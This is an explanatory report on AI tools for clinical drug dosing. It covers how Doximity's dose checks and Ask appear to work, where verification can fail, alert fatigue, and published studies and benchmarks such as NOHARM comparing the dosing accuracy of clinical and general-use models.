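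However, a tool can give the right answer only if the question is interpreted correctly. Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple program that extracted the drug, amount and time from each question and applied the drug label's rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got about a third of those right. Language models handle ordinary wording far better, so products use them to interpret questions before calling the tools, but the model still has to choose the right indication and pass on the right values. If it sends a calculator a creatinine of 134 in the wrong unit, the calculator will return the wrong clearance even though its arithmetic is correct.

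Newer models are better at noticing missing facts, although GPT-5.6-terra still missed 9 of the 42 unclear questions. Progress on guessing varies by developer. The evidence on false premises is weaker because most published tests used models older than the current flagships. Retrieval alone is unlikely to prevent false-premise errors, because a model can retrieve the correct methotrexate label and still tell a patient how to split a daily dose unless it first checks the question against the label.

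## How does a dose verification tool work, and what can it miss?

A dose verification tool compares a proposed dose with a reference source and flags any mismatch. Hospitals had such tools long before language models. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Dosing Order Check User Manual* (2014) covers one for the US veterans' health system. A conventional tool checks an order that a doctor has entered in separate boxes for the drug, amount and frequency. A tool for AI answers also has to find the dose in ordinary prose, and it may have no information about the patient beyond what the doctor typed.

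### What Doximity has published

Doximity has published almost nothing about DoseCheck. On December 5, 2026, Doximity's release notes had no entry for it, though they cover changes as small as a page for testing network connections. Searches found no account of which reference DoseCheck uses, whether it reads the patient's record, or whether it corrects a wrong dose or only shows a warning.

The closest substitute is Mullie's June 2026 post on how Doximity Ask works. DoseCheck may share some of this design, but that is an inference, because Mullie doesn't mention DoseCheck in the post.

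In Ask, the language model interprets the question, searches for evidence and calls tools from a fixed list of calculators and lookups. The lookups are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Ask gets its exact facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as labeled links between items such as drugs, indications, interactions and doses. For enoxaparin, a graph like this might link the drug to "deep vein clot", then to "creatinine clearance below 30", and then to "1 mg/kg once a day". The model copies the dose from the end of that chain.

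Ask also retrieves text from a library of guidelines, trials and drug labels. Physicians decide what belongs in the library and remove guidelines when newer versions replace them. If Ask finds no acceptable evidence, it is supposed to decline to answer. Doximity separately measures how often Ask declines when acceptable evidence was available.

Since May 2026, doctors have also been able to check Ask's doses themselves. When a question names a drug, Ask shows the drug's monograph before the AI answer, with standard, weight-based and kidney-adjusted doses (Blau, 2026, *Drug Questions in Ask Now Return a Peer-Reviewed Monograph*). The monograph stays the same however the doctor words the question. It helps only if the doctor compares it with the answer, and a busy doctor may read only the answer. It's also unclear how many drugs have a monograph, because Doximity put the number at over 3,200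 in one post and at 2,200+ in a June release note, *Ask* (2026).

All of this helps Ask produce the right dose, which is different from checking one. Mullie lists verification among the steps behind an answer but doesn't explain how Ask verifies a dose. He acknowledges that an answer can pass automated checks and still contain a clinically meaningful error. DoseCheck could be a new check on Ask's finished answers, a check on doctors' own prescriptions, or a new name for the existing lookups.

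### Checking the enoxaparin dose

Suppose a general-use model recommends "enoxaparin 60 mg every 12 hours" for the 80-year-old woman with a clot in her leg. The correct dose is 60 mg once a day, because her creatinine clearance is only about 24 mL/min. A generic check would go through these steps:

1. Extract the parts of the dose from the answer. The drug is enoxaparin, the amount is 60, the unit is milligrams and the frequency is every 12 hours. The answer doesn't give a route, so the tool has to ask or assume an injection under the skin.
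2. Convert names and units to a standard form. "Lovenox" becomes enoxaparin, and "every 12 hours", "twice daily" and "BID" all become two doses a day. The daily total is 120 mg.
3. Gather the patient's details. She is 80, weighs 60 kg, has a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL and is having treatment at home for a deep vein clot. A calculator uses these to estimate her clearance.
4. Find the matching rule in the drug's monograph. For a deep vein clot and a clearance below 30, the rule is 1 mg/kg once a day, or 60 mg.
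5. Compare the two doses. The amount per injection is right, but the frequency is wrong, and the daily total is double what it should be.
6. Pass, flag or correct the dose. The tool should flag this one, and it could suggest "60 mg once a day" and give the reason.

A tool that compared only the amount per injection would miss this error, because the answer and the correct dose are both 60 mg per injection. A tool that relied on general limits for each age group would miss it too. According to Healthcare Economist, the Dose-Chek table in Medi-Span, a Wolters Kluwer drug database, lists minimum, usual and maximum daily doses, maximum single doses and durations for normal adults, older adults, children and infants. (The name is very close to Doximity's DoseCheck, but no source connects the two products.) Any daily maximum for older adults has to allow for a 100 kg patient with healthy kidneys,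 who needs 200 mg of enoxaparin a day. This woman's 120 mg is well below that. Such a table would catch a tenfold error, such as 600 mg every 12 hours, but not a doubled dose that is wrong only because of her kidneys.

### Where each step can fail

Extraction is harder when an answer contains more than one dose, such as "60 mg every 12 hours, or once daily if kidney function is poor". The tool flags an arguably correct answer if it extracts only the first half, but if it accepts either half, it passes an answer that a hurried doctor could easily misread.

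The tool may also use a language model for the extraction, and that model can miscopy the dose. Stanford University researchers built a model called MEDIC that turned doctors' prescriptions into directions for patients more accurately than broader language models did. Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, said that training barely penalizes a general model for small errors. Changing "once" to "twice" in a dosing schedule is a small error in the text, but it doubles the dose.

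A dose verification tool can fail when the same dose is written in two different units. In some countries, a 60 mg enoxaparin syringe is also labeled "6,000 IU" (international units). A tool that can't convert between the two will either flag a correct dose or fail to check it.

Missing patient details are more dangerous, because the check can appear to have worked. If nobody enters the woman's creatinine, the tool may fall back on the usual rule of 1 mg/kg every 12 hours and approve a dose that matches it. The doctor may then trust the dose more than if there had been no check. KevinMD's *4 questions to ask about enterprise AI drug dosing* (2026), an article on choosing dosing software, argues that the most effective tools prompt clinicians for missing context. An old value can be as harmful as a missing one. If her creatinine was 1.0 yesterday and the tool uses that figure, it will calculate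 her clearance as 42.5 mL/min and approve the double dose.

A tool that can read the patient's record is less likely to lack these details. In September 2026, Doximity announced that Novant Health, a US hospital system, would bring its clinical AI into Epic, a widely used patient record system. A dose check there could in principle find the latest weight and creatinine itself. Doximity Prescribe, launched in May, lets doctors send prescriptions from their phones without logging in to the patient's record, so a dose check in that app might depend on what the doctor remembers to type. No source found so far says whether DoseCheck works in either place.

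The tool can also match the wrong indication, especially if the doctor doesn't give one. Suppose it checks the woman's enoxaparin dose against the rule for preventing clots after a knee replacement, which is 30 mg once a day for a clearance below 30. It would correctly flag 60 mg every 12 hours, but the dose it suggested would be half what she needs, and her clot could grow. If the tool shows which indication it used, the doctor has a chance to notice the mistake.

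Off-label doses cause false alarms. FPnotebook lists enoxaparin 40 mg twice a day for preventing clots in severely obese patients. That dose isn't on the drug's label, so a check based only on the label would flag it. A reference that also covers off-label uses avoids some of these alarms. For example, the entry for the heart drug amiodarone in Lexi-Drugs, a database in Wolters Kluwer's Lexidrug reference, includes an off-label use for premature heartbeats. But somebody still has to decide which off-label doses have enough evidence to pass.

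### Errors in the reference

The drug reference can be wrong. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Lexidrug revisions*, a public list of corrections to the company's drug databases, has at least ten entries from March to November 2026, and several of those corrections affected doses. The company describes such revisions as rare, and publishing them is good practice because it lets customers see what changed.

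One error in the Facts and Comparisons database involved selexipag, a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The adult maximum is 1,600 micrograms twice a day, or once a day for patients with liver impairment. Until August, the database gave the limit for liver impairment as 1,600 *milligrams*, which is a thousand times too high. If a model omitted the liver adjustment and recommended the usual maximum, the daily total would be 3,200 micrograms, or 3.2 milligrams. A program that compared daily totals with the incorrect limit would accept that dose, and even a hundredfold overdose.

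Other corrections would have caused different problems:

- An entry on lorazepam, a sedative, gave a range for children of "0.2 to 0.1 mg/kg". A program that read this literally would reject every dose, because no number is both at least 0.2 and at most 0.1. The corrected range is 0.05 to 0.1 mg/kg.
- The entry on belzutifan, a cancer drug, set the threshold for severe liver impairment at 1.5 times the normal upper limit of bilirubin, when it should have been three times. A patient at twice the limit would have been in the wrong category.
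- The amiodarone entry described the off-label use but left out the dose, so a tool would have had nothing to compare.
- An entry on potassium chloride solution gave one of its three concentrations as 0.67 milligrams per milliliter, when it should have been 0.67 milliequivalents, the usual unit for potassium. One milliequivalent of potassium chloride is about 75 milligrams.

These mistakes were in text written for people. A tool that uses separate, coded dose tables might not have had the same mistakes, but people have to enter and update those tables too. A deterministic lookup always returns what is in the database, including any errors.

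### Drugs the answer never mentions

A dose check also can't detect when an answer omits a drug the patient needs, because it only examines the doses given. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat an adult with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model recommends 50 mg of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, but leaves out epinephrine, the drug most likely to save the patient's life. The diphenhydramine dose is normal, so the check passes the answer.

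To catch this, a tool would have to work out from the patient's condition which drugs the answer should contain, which is a much larger task than checking a number. Mullie writes that Doximity treats omissions as safety failures in their own right and rewards Ask during training for including important information. This training may make omissions less common, but it changes how the model answers, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

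### False alarms

A check that catches most errors can still produce more false alarms than real ones. Take some invented numbers. A tool checks 10,000 doses, of which 500 are wrong. It catches 90% of the wrong doses and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones:

Wrong doses caught: 500 × 0.9 = 450
Wrong doses missed: 500 − 450 = 50
False alarms: 9,500 × 0.05 = 475

The tool raises 925 flags, and 475 of them (51%) are false. Correct doses outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the correct doses produces many false flags.

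The table compares this example with two others, also using invented numbers. In the second row, the tool is the same but the AI model has improved and makes only 100 errors. In the third, the model makes 500 errors again, and the developer has made the tool less sensitive.

| | Wrong doses | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 500 | 450 | 50 | 475 | 51% |
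| Same tool, better AI model | 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 85% |
| Less sensitive tool (catches 80%, wrongly flags 1%) | 500 | 400 | 100 | 95 | 19% |

The tool's flags become less trustworthy when the AI model improves, even though the tool hasn't changed. A developer who tunes a dose check for one model may therefore need to retune it for the next.

False alarms matter because doctors learn to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. The evidence comes from the ordering systems doctors already use. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode drug safety alerts in 49% to 96% of cases. Many overrides are sensible, since many alerts are wrong or trivial. But Karen Nanji and colleagues, who studied about 157,000 alerts to outpatient clinicians in 2014, found that clinicians overrode 78% of kidney-related alerts, the type that would protect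 the woman taking enoxaparin. They judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate.

Clinicians can dismiss an alert even when the overdose is enormous. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 2013 case in *The Digital Doctor*. A doctor there meant to order 160 mg of an antibiotic for a 16-year-old boy but entered 160 mg *per kilogram*. The boy weighed 38.6 kg, so the order came to 38½ tablets instead of one. The software alerted both the doctor and a pharmacist, and each dismissed the alert. A nurse gave the boy all the tablets, and he had a seizure but survived.

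If doctors ignore many alerts, a less sensitive tool can be the better choice. If doctors act on only half of the original tool's flags, they fix about 225 of the 500 errors. If they trust the less sensitive tool more and act on 80% of its flags, they fix about 320, even though it misses twice as many errors.

A tool could avoid alert fatigue by correcting doses before the doctor sees them, but each false alarm would then change a correct dose. With the original numbers, the tool would fix up to 450 wrong doses and alter 475 correct ones. Some of those 475 changes might be harmless, such as replacing one accepted dose with another, but others would introduce errors that the AI model hadn't made.

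It isn't clear how far the hospital evidence applies to AI answers. A doctor reading an answer hasn't placed an order yet and may be more willing to reconsider. Doctors might also see fewer alerts, because they only ask about doses they are unsure of. A company could help settle this by reporting how often doctors changed a dose after a flag, and how often they were right to.

### Giving other models the same reference

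UpToDate Expert AI, a competing clinical AI product from Wolters Kluwer, also relies on a drug reference for its doses. In August, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described its dosing guidance as available to US users. The answers draw on Lexidrug, which also supports dosing in the ordinary UpToDate, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Align dosing decisions across care teams*. Neither page describes a separate check of the finished answer, so the feature seems closer to Ask's lookups than to a dose verification tool.

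Wolters Kluwer presents the shared source as an advantage because doctors, nurses and pharmacists all see the same dosing information. This prevents some confusion, but it also means the checks aren't independent. If Expert AI repeats a mistake from Lexidrug and the pharmacist then checks the dose in Lexidrug, the mistake will appear to be confirmed.

Such a mistake is easier to notice when a doctor can compare two separate sources. In October 2026, Doximity and Wolters Kluwer agreed to show an answer drawn from UpToDate next to Ask's own, for health systems that use both products (Phull, 2026, *Doximity and Wolters Kluwer Sign Partnership to Bring UpToDate to Doximity Ask*). If the two answers give different doses, the doctor has a reason to look further. The doctor has to make this comparison manually, and Phull's post doesn't present it as part of DoseCheck.

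These products depend heavily on their references. The evidence so far suggests that giving a general-use model the same material helps but isn't enough. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on potassium dosing, tested GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model, with and without a dosing guideline. The guideline raised the model's accuracy from 45% to 65% and cut its errors from 165 to 104. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5-Chat and would probably make fewer errors.

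Reading a guideline is also harder for a model than using a lookup tool. With only the text, the model has to find the right rule, apply it and do the arithmetic. A tool does all of that once the model supplies the right inputs. If a general-use model had the same lookups and calculators as Ask, most of the difference in doses would probably disappear, because both systems would get their numbers from the same tools.

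Ask might keep some advantages over a general-use model with the same tools. Doximity trains its model to decide when to call a tool and when to decline, while a general-use model might answer from memory instead. Clinical products also have access to licensed drug data and, in some hospitals, may have access to patient records.

Researchers could separate these effects by giving one general-use model the same dosing questions three times, once with no reference, once with the monographs as text, and once with the lookup tools. They would compare each result with Ask's. If the model with tools matched Ask, a hospital could get similar accuracy by connecting a good drug database to whichever model it already uses. No source found so far shows that Doximity has run this comparison.

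## What have other researchers found when they tested AI on dosing?

Researchers who weren't selling a dosing product have also found that AI models often give wrong doses. The models' scores range from 100% to below 30%, mainly because the tests use very different questions. None of these studies included Doximity's dose verification tool, so they can't confirm the comparison Hughes reported, but they show which dosing tasks are hardest for the models.

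### Potassium under realistic rules

Doctors often have to replace potassium in hospital patients, and a small mistake can cause a fatal heart rhythm. An earlier benchmark for AI agents, MedAgentBench, includes a potassium task with a single dosing rule, so a model needs only a subtraction and a multiplication to get full marks. For example, if the rule were to give 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 that the blood level falls below 3.5, a patient at 3.1 would be 0.4 below and need 40 milliequivalents.

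A dose of 40 milliequivalents of potassium may be right for one patient and dangerous for another. A patient whose kidneys have failed can't excrete the excess. A patient with low magnesium will keep losing potassium until someone corrects the magnesium too. A patient who can't swallow has to get the potassium slowly through a vein.

For *Don't stop the heart*, a panel of clinicians wrote a set of dosing principles and 20 cases meant to reflect this complexity. The researchers gave each case to GPT-5-Chat three times with the principles and three times without. They asked the model for the target level, dose, route, timing of blood tests and any other treatment needed, and how confident it was.

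The principles raised the model's accuracy from 45% to 65%. The remaining errors were most common in dosing and one other area. The model reported high confidence every time, although it rated more than three-quarters of the cases as highly complex.

Differences of opinion may explain some of those errors, but they can't explain all of them. When 54 outside clinicians reviewed the cases, they agreed at least somewhat with the recommended management only 66.8% of the time. But the researchers also scored potential harm, which remained considerable even with the principles.

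### OpenEvidence gets a dose wrong

A product built for clinicians can also make dangerous errors. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues. OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high dose for a heart medication. When the researchers asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply to the question.

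Previous studies had largely overlooked mistakes in how OpenEvidence summarizes its sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a Wisconsin health librarians' blog. These mistakes are hard to notice because the citation is real. A doctor has to read the paper to find that it concerns different patients.

Bergsbaken's team combined a literature review with a set of specific drug questions. This design can show that OpenEvidence makes such errors, but not how often. Even a low rate would matter, since the company claims almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools alongside other resources.

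In a study summarized in Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026), Surbaugh and Moeller asked four AI tools how to start long-acting antipsychotic injections and what to do after a missed one. OpenEvidence was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. OpenEvidence gave one wrong answer, which implies about 20 questions. Most of the errors concerned missed injections, where the correct advice can depend on the drug, how late the patient is and how many injections the patient has already had.

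Twenty questions are too few to establish a low error rate. If OpenEvidence's true error rate on such questions were 20%, it would still have about a 7% chance of making no more than one mistake.

### Antibiotics when the kidneys fail

The most detailed of these studies, *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), concerns patients whose kidneys have suddenly stopped working. It tested six products, mostly in their free versions, between July and September 2025. Six investigators each entered the same three cases, which gave 18 first answers per product.

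One case is a 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and needs the antibiotic cefepime. Her creatinine has doubled in a day, from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL, and she has passed no urine for 24 hours. The Cockcroft-Gault formula gives her a clearance of about 27 mL/min, but her true clearance is close to zero because she is making no urine. A model that only applies the formula will overestimate how fast her body removes the drug. The other two cases are children connected to machines that filter their blood continuously, so the dose also depends on the machine's settings.

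The investigators counted an answer as fully correct if it matched their dose, interval and infusion time, and as partly correct if only the total daily dose matched. They did this twice, first against their own review of the research and then against LexiComp, the drug reference now called Lexidrug:

| Product | Agreement with the research review | Agreement with LexiComp |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% |
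| Microsoft Copilot | 69% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% |

Both columns show scores for the same answers, graded with different answer keys. Claude drops from a tie for second place to second from last. OpenEvidence stays first, but its lead over Copilot shrinks from 25 percentage points to three. OpenEvidence searches medical literature, so a key based on that literature may give it an advantage.

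Some of the wrong answers were dangerous. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was making no urine. The upper figure is a full dose for a severe infection in an adult with healthy kidneys, and too much cefepime can damage the nervous system.

Claude made two errors in one answer about a 10 kg toddler who needed meropenem, another antibiotic. It recommended an underdose of 320 to 400 mg a day, when the research supports 800 to 1,200 mg. It then converted that dose to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, which is ten times the correct conversion. A nurse who set the pump by that hourly rate would give the child an overdose of 3,120 to 4,080 mg a day.

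The products also gave inconsistent doses. When an investigator asked the same question three times in new browser sessions, ChatGPT's highest daily dose was on average 469% above its lowest, or nearly six times as much. For OpenEvidence, the average difference was 50%. Hambrick and colleagues call this variation a predictable consequence of how language models generate text, but the large gap between products suggests that developers can reduce it.

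Equations did not make the answers more reliable. ChatGPT used equations for how the body handles a drug in 15 of its 18 answers, and the investigators judged all of them appropriate, but OpenEvidence used none and came much closer to the recommended doses. Stating uncertainty didn't reliably help either. Claude's answers all stated uncertainty and none of ChatGPT's did, yet Claude matched LexiComp less often than ChatGPT.

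The study has only three cases, all unusual, and experts disagree about some of the correct doses. Its results are weak evidence of how the same products would handle a common prescription.

### Kidney adjustment in ordinary older patients

*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) used more typical cases: the medication lists of 100 real patients from a German geriatric hospital, who were taking 11 drugs each on average. In October 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the research assistant Scite whether any doses needed adjusting for the patient's kidney function. They asked in two languages and on two dates, and got 1,600 answers.

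A pharmacist graded each answer out of 21 points. ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76% in English, and Gemini had the lowest, 43% in German. Scores for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite fell as kidney function worsened. These correlations were modest (−0.22 to −0.36), but potential harm rose more clearly over the same range. The chatbots were therefore less reliable for the patients who most needed a dose adjustment. Only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, so the evidence is weakest for the sickest patients.

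Barbonus and colleagues, who describe the answers as highly reproducible, compared average scores eight days apart. An average can stay the same while individual answers improve or get worse. Hambrick and colleagues compared the doses themselves, so their results on antibiotics don't necessarily conflict with that finding.

### Children's doses and the nurse comparison

The best-known result in favor of AI comes from children's medicine, where most doses depend on weight. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine calculations to 101 nurses from children's and newborn departments and to three models. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 answered all nine correctly. The nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got six of the nine right.

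The nurses got about seven in every 100 answers wrong, and 17% of them missed the hardest question. They were answering a survey, and Hannah Harp pointed out in a summary for clinicians on the website JournalFeed that nurses probably make more mistakes under pressure. She added that the models might do worse in more complicated situations. Even in 2024, a model checking this arithmetic could have caught some errors.

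But the questions supplied the dose. In one, a doctor orders 10 mg/kg of the painkiller dipyrone for a 10 kg child, and the bottle contains 1.25 g in 5 mL:

10 mg/kg × 10 kg = 100 mg
1.25 g in 5 mL = 250 mg per mL
100 ÷ 250 = 0.4 mL

The calculation requires no knowledge of dipyrone. If the doctor had mistakenly ordered 100 mg/kg, the same arithmetic would correctly give 4 mL, even though that dose would be ten times too high.

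Nine questions are also too few to settle how accurate a model is, since one that got 28% of such questions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering all nine correctly. The speed comparison is even weaker. The models took 16 to 75 seconds and the nurses averaged 27 minutes, but the nurses' times had a standard deviation of 2.3 hours, probably because some nurses left the online survey open while doing something else.

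Newer research shows how much the perfect score depended on the task. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested whether GPT-5, GPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini could find errors, including wrong doses and wrong drugs, in 60 children's prescriptions. The models had to know what each prescription should have been, and they were tested in English and a second language. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 93%. GPT-4o, which had scored 100% on the nurses' questions, scored 77% in English. All four models were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions.

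### Antibiotic choices and complete treatment plans

OpenAI's o1 did best in a comparison of 14 models on antibiotic prescribing, with correct answers in 43 of 60 cases. The review *Evolution of technology and disparities in antimicrobial stewardship* reports that models chose the right drug in 30% to 72% of cases and the right dose in 27% to 97%. Another review, *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, gives different ranges for what appears to be the same comparison, including 0% to 92% for dose and duration. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but both reviews show very large differences between models.

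Complete treatment plans are harder because a model has to choose every drug and dose. For *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, critical care clinicians wrote eight intensive care cases and asked four models for a full medication plan. Seven clinicians reviewed the plans and found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 errors per plan, depending on the model, and life-threatening recommendations in 16% to 57% of plans. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which date from 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

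Stricter instructions can reduce dosing errors without eliminating them. TacroAI 2.0 is a version of GPT that follows a hospital protocol for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted kidney. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* reports that better prompts reduced wrong final doses from 20.8% of cases to 14.9%. The researchers appear to have tested their own tool, so this result needs some of the same caution as Doximity's.

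### Why the error rates differ so much

These tests have so little in common that an average of their results would be meaningless:

| Study | Task | Systems | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and colleagues | Calculate from a given dose | GPT-4o, Claude 3, Llama 3 8B | 100%, 100% and 67%; nurses 93% | Nine questions |
| Pharmacy Times, on Surbaugh and Moeller | Start or resume antipsychotic injections | Four, including OpenEvidence and ChatGPT | 95% for OpenEvidence, 40% for ChatGPT | About 20 questions |
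| *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* | Find errors in children's prescriptions | GPT-5 and three others | 53–93% | Combines dose and drug errors |
| Hambrick and colleagues | Dose antibiotics in kidney failure | GPT-5 and five others | 28–94% | Three unusual cases |
| Barbonus and colleagues | Adjust drug lists for kidney function | GPT-4o and three others | Median scores of 43–76% | Score covers more than doses |
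| *Don’t stop the heart* | Replace potassium | GPT-5-Chat | 45%, or 65% with rules | 20 cases, disputed answers |
| UW–Madison School of Pharmacy | Answer selected drug questions | OpenEvidence | One dangerously high dose | No error rate |
| *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* | Write intensive care plans | GPT-4 and three others | 4.1–6.9 errors per plan | Eight cases, old models |

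Calculation is much easier for these models than recalling or choosing a dose. GPT-4o's results show this most clearly, because the same model scored 100% on calculation but 77% when it had to recall or choose the dose. Tests that supply the dose in the question leave out the hardest part for the models.

Missing patient data can distort a score in either direction. Barbonus and colleagues gave the chatbots each patient's kidney function and drug list, but not the patient's weight or the reason for each drug. The correct dose of enoxaparin depends on both, so a chatbot could match the reference answer and still be wrong for the real patient, or lose points for a dose that was right for an indication the prompt left out. By contrast, Hambrick and colleagues specified even the drug concentration needed to kill the bacteria. They acknowledge that less experienced users would probably leave out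 such details. A test with complete information doesn't show whether a model would detect missing information.

Grading also has a large effect on scores. In the German study, only 8 of the 21 points were for the correctness and accuracy of the dosing advice. The rest were mostly for completeness and references, so an answer that earned none of those 8 points could still score 13, or 62%. The antibiotic researchers gave no credit for a wrong daily total, however good the explanation.

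It also matters whether researchers count doses or patients. Suppose a model gets each drug right 95% of the time, and a patient takes 11 drugs, about the average in the German study. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is right is:

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57, or 57%

For the same model, one researcher could report a 5% error rate and another could report that 43% of patients had at least one wrong dose.

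Finally, a model's brand name is a poor guide to its performance. Gemini came last in the antibiotic study, which used the free Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, placed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from the same generation, in the top group on a test covering 14 types of prescription error. They also trained a mid-range model specifically for prescription review, and it then rivaled the leading general-use models on short-answer questions.

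The newest general-use model in the table is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably score higher on most of these tests, though nobody can tell from the old results by how much. Hambrick and colleagues published their three prompts word for word, so a hospital pharmacist could repeat that test on a current model in an afternoon.

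## Are clinical AI products safer than general-use models?

Doximity's dosing research supports the broader claim that AI built for medicine is safer than general-use models, and that claim helps the company sell its products. The main independent evidence on the claim, from June and July 2026, is mixed. Researchers from Stanford and Harvard found that clinical AI products made fewer dangerous errors, while researchers at New York University (NYU) found that general-use models gave better answers.

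### How NOHARM scores an answer

NOHARM, the safety benchmark that Doximity has advertised, comes from ARISE, a research network led by Stanford and Harvard physicians. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *First, do NOHARM*. In the first version, they tested 31 models on 100 cases and found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Omissions made up 76.6% of the errors. The July 2026 revision has 1,100 tasks and includes clinical products from AMBOSS, Doximity, Glass Health and OpenEvidence.

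The cases come from messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice about a patient. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed details to hide the patients' identities. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her next infusion is in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised canceling it for now and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with other drugs to reduce the reaction, and got a worse grade.

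To grade such answers, the researchers compiled a list of actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models suggested 17,278 actions, which the researchers merged into 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that the doctor should take the action, and a rating of 3 or less means that the doctor should not. An answer contains a severe error if it omits an action that all three physicians rated 9 or recommends one that all three rated 1, because these errors carry the most potential harm.

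A grading program built on Google's Gemini models matches each answer to the list. Its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as closely as physicians' grades agreed with one another.

The main score combines precision, the share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall, the share of the needed actions that it recommended. Both give a mild item a weight of 1, a moderate item 8 and a severe item 24. The result is called an F1 score:

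F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient needs three actions, one of each severity, with a total weight of 33. A model recommends the mild and moderate ones, leaves out the severe one and adds nothing inappropriate:

Precision: 9 ÷ 9 = 100%
Recall: 9 ÷ 33 ≈ 27%
F1: 2 × 1 × 0.27 ÷ (1 + 0.27) ≈ 43%

The model scores 43% even though everything it recommended was right. It would have scored 98% if it had left out only the mild action. The weights are somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose them because the rankings stayed stable when they tried similar weights, not because they had calculated that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

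### What the July results showed

The four clinical products had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-use models (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). Giving no advice would have had that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

These percentages do not predict how many patients would be harmed. The grading program often counts advice as missing if the answer only implies it, and many of the omissions were about counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But the program grades every system the same way, so its strictness doesn't obviously explain why the clinical products did better.

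Some of the clinical products' advantage may come from their instructions. When the researchers told the models to give complete recommendations, the general-use models improved and the clinical products got worse, probably because the clinical products' developers had already given them careful instructions. The clinical products still did better as a group under every prompt, but a doctor can apparently close part of the gap by asking a general-use model for a complete plan.

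Search may explain some of the remaining difference. All four clinical products look up medical references before they answer. Wu and colleagues tested the general-use models through an API, which lets one program send questions to another, and they don't mention web search when describing their method. Doctors who use ChatGPT or Gemini in a browser can usually have it search the web.

The clinical products in the study were also self-selected. Jonathan Chen, one of the senior researchers, told Palmer that each company chose whether to join. Wolters Kluwer, for example, did not provide API access to UpToDate Expert AI. A company that expected a poor result had a reason to stay out, so the findings may not apply to clinical AI products in general.

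Participating companies supply the API connection themselves, according to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, so doctors may not get exactly the same system. The researchers also typed the 100 original cases into several clinical products by hand, and every product tested both ways scored lower by hand than through its API. The manual tests were slightly earlier, in April and May, so later updates could explain the difference.

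### Two companies in first place

AMBOSS and Doximity both advertised first place on NOHARM, but they cited different tests. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports an F1 score of 86.15% and potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. Those figures come from the automated test, which covers all 1,100 tasks and provides the study's main result.

In a press release that quotes Mullie, Doximity put Ask first on the study's "real-world clinical sample", before the cases and answers became public. That description fits the manual test of 100 cases, though Doximity did not call it that. In a later financial announcement, the company called Ask the top-performing US-based model, which excludes the Berlin-based AMBOSS.

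OpenEvidence (2026) advertised a third result from the same paper. In a separate trial that let doctors use any tool for some cases, they chose OpenEvidence more often than all other AI chatbots combined. Palmer reported that none of them chose Doximity. This result measures the tools' popularity, not the safety of their answers.

The order of the four clinical products means little in any case, because none of the differences in their automated results was statistically significant. The 1,100 tasks are 11 versions of each of 100 cases, and a model that fails one version often fails the others. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85. A standard correction gives the equivalent number of unrelated cases:

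1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 183
1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.85) ≈ 116

With 150 unrelated cases, the difference between 2.9% and 5.4% would be about four severe failures against eight.

### The objection to re-testing

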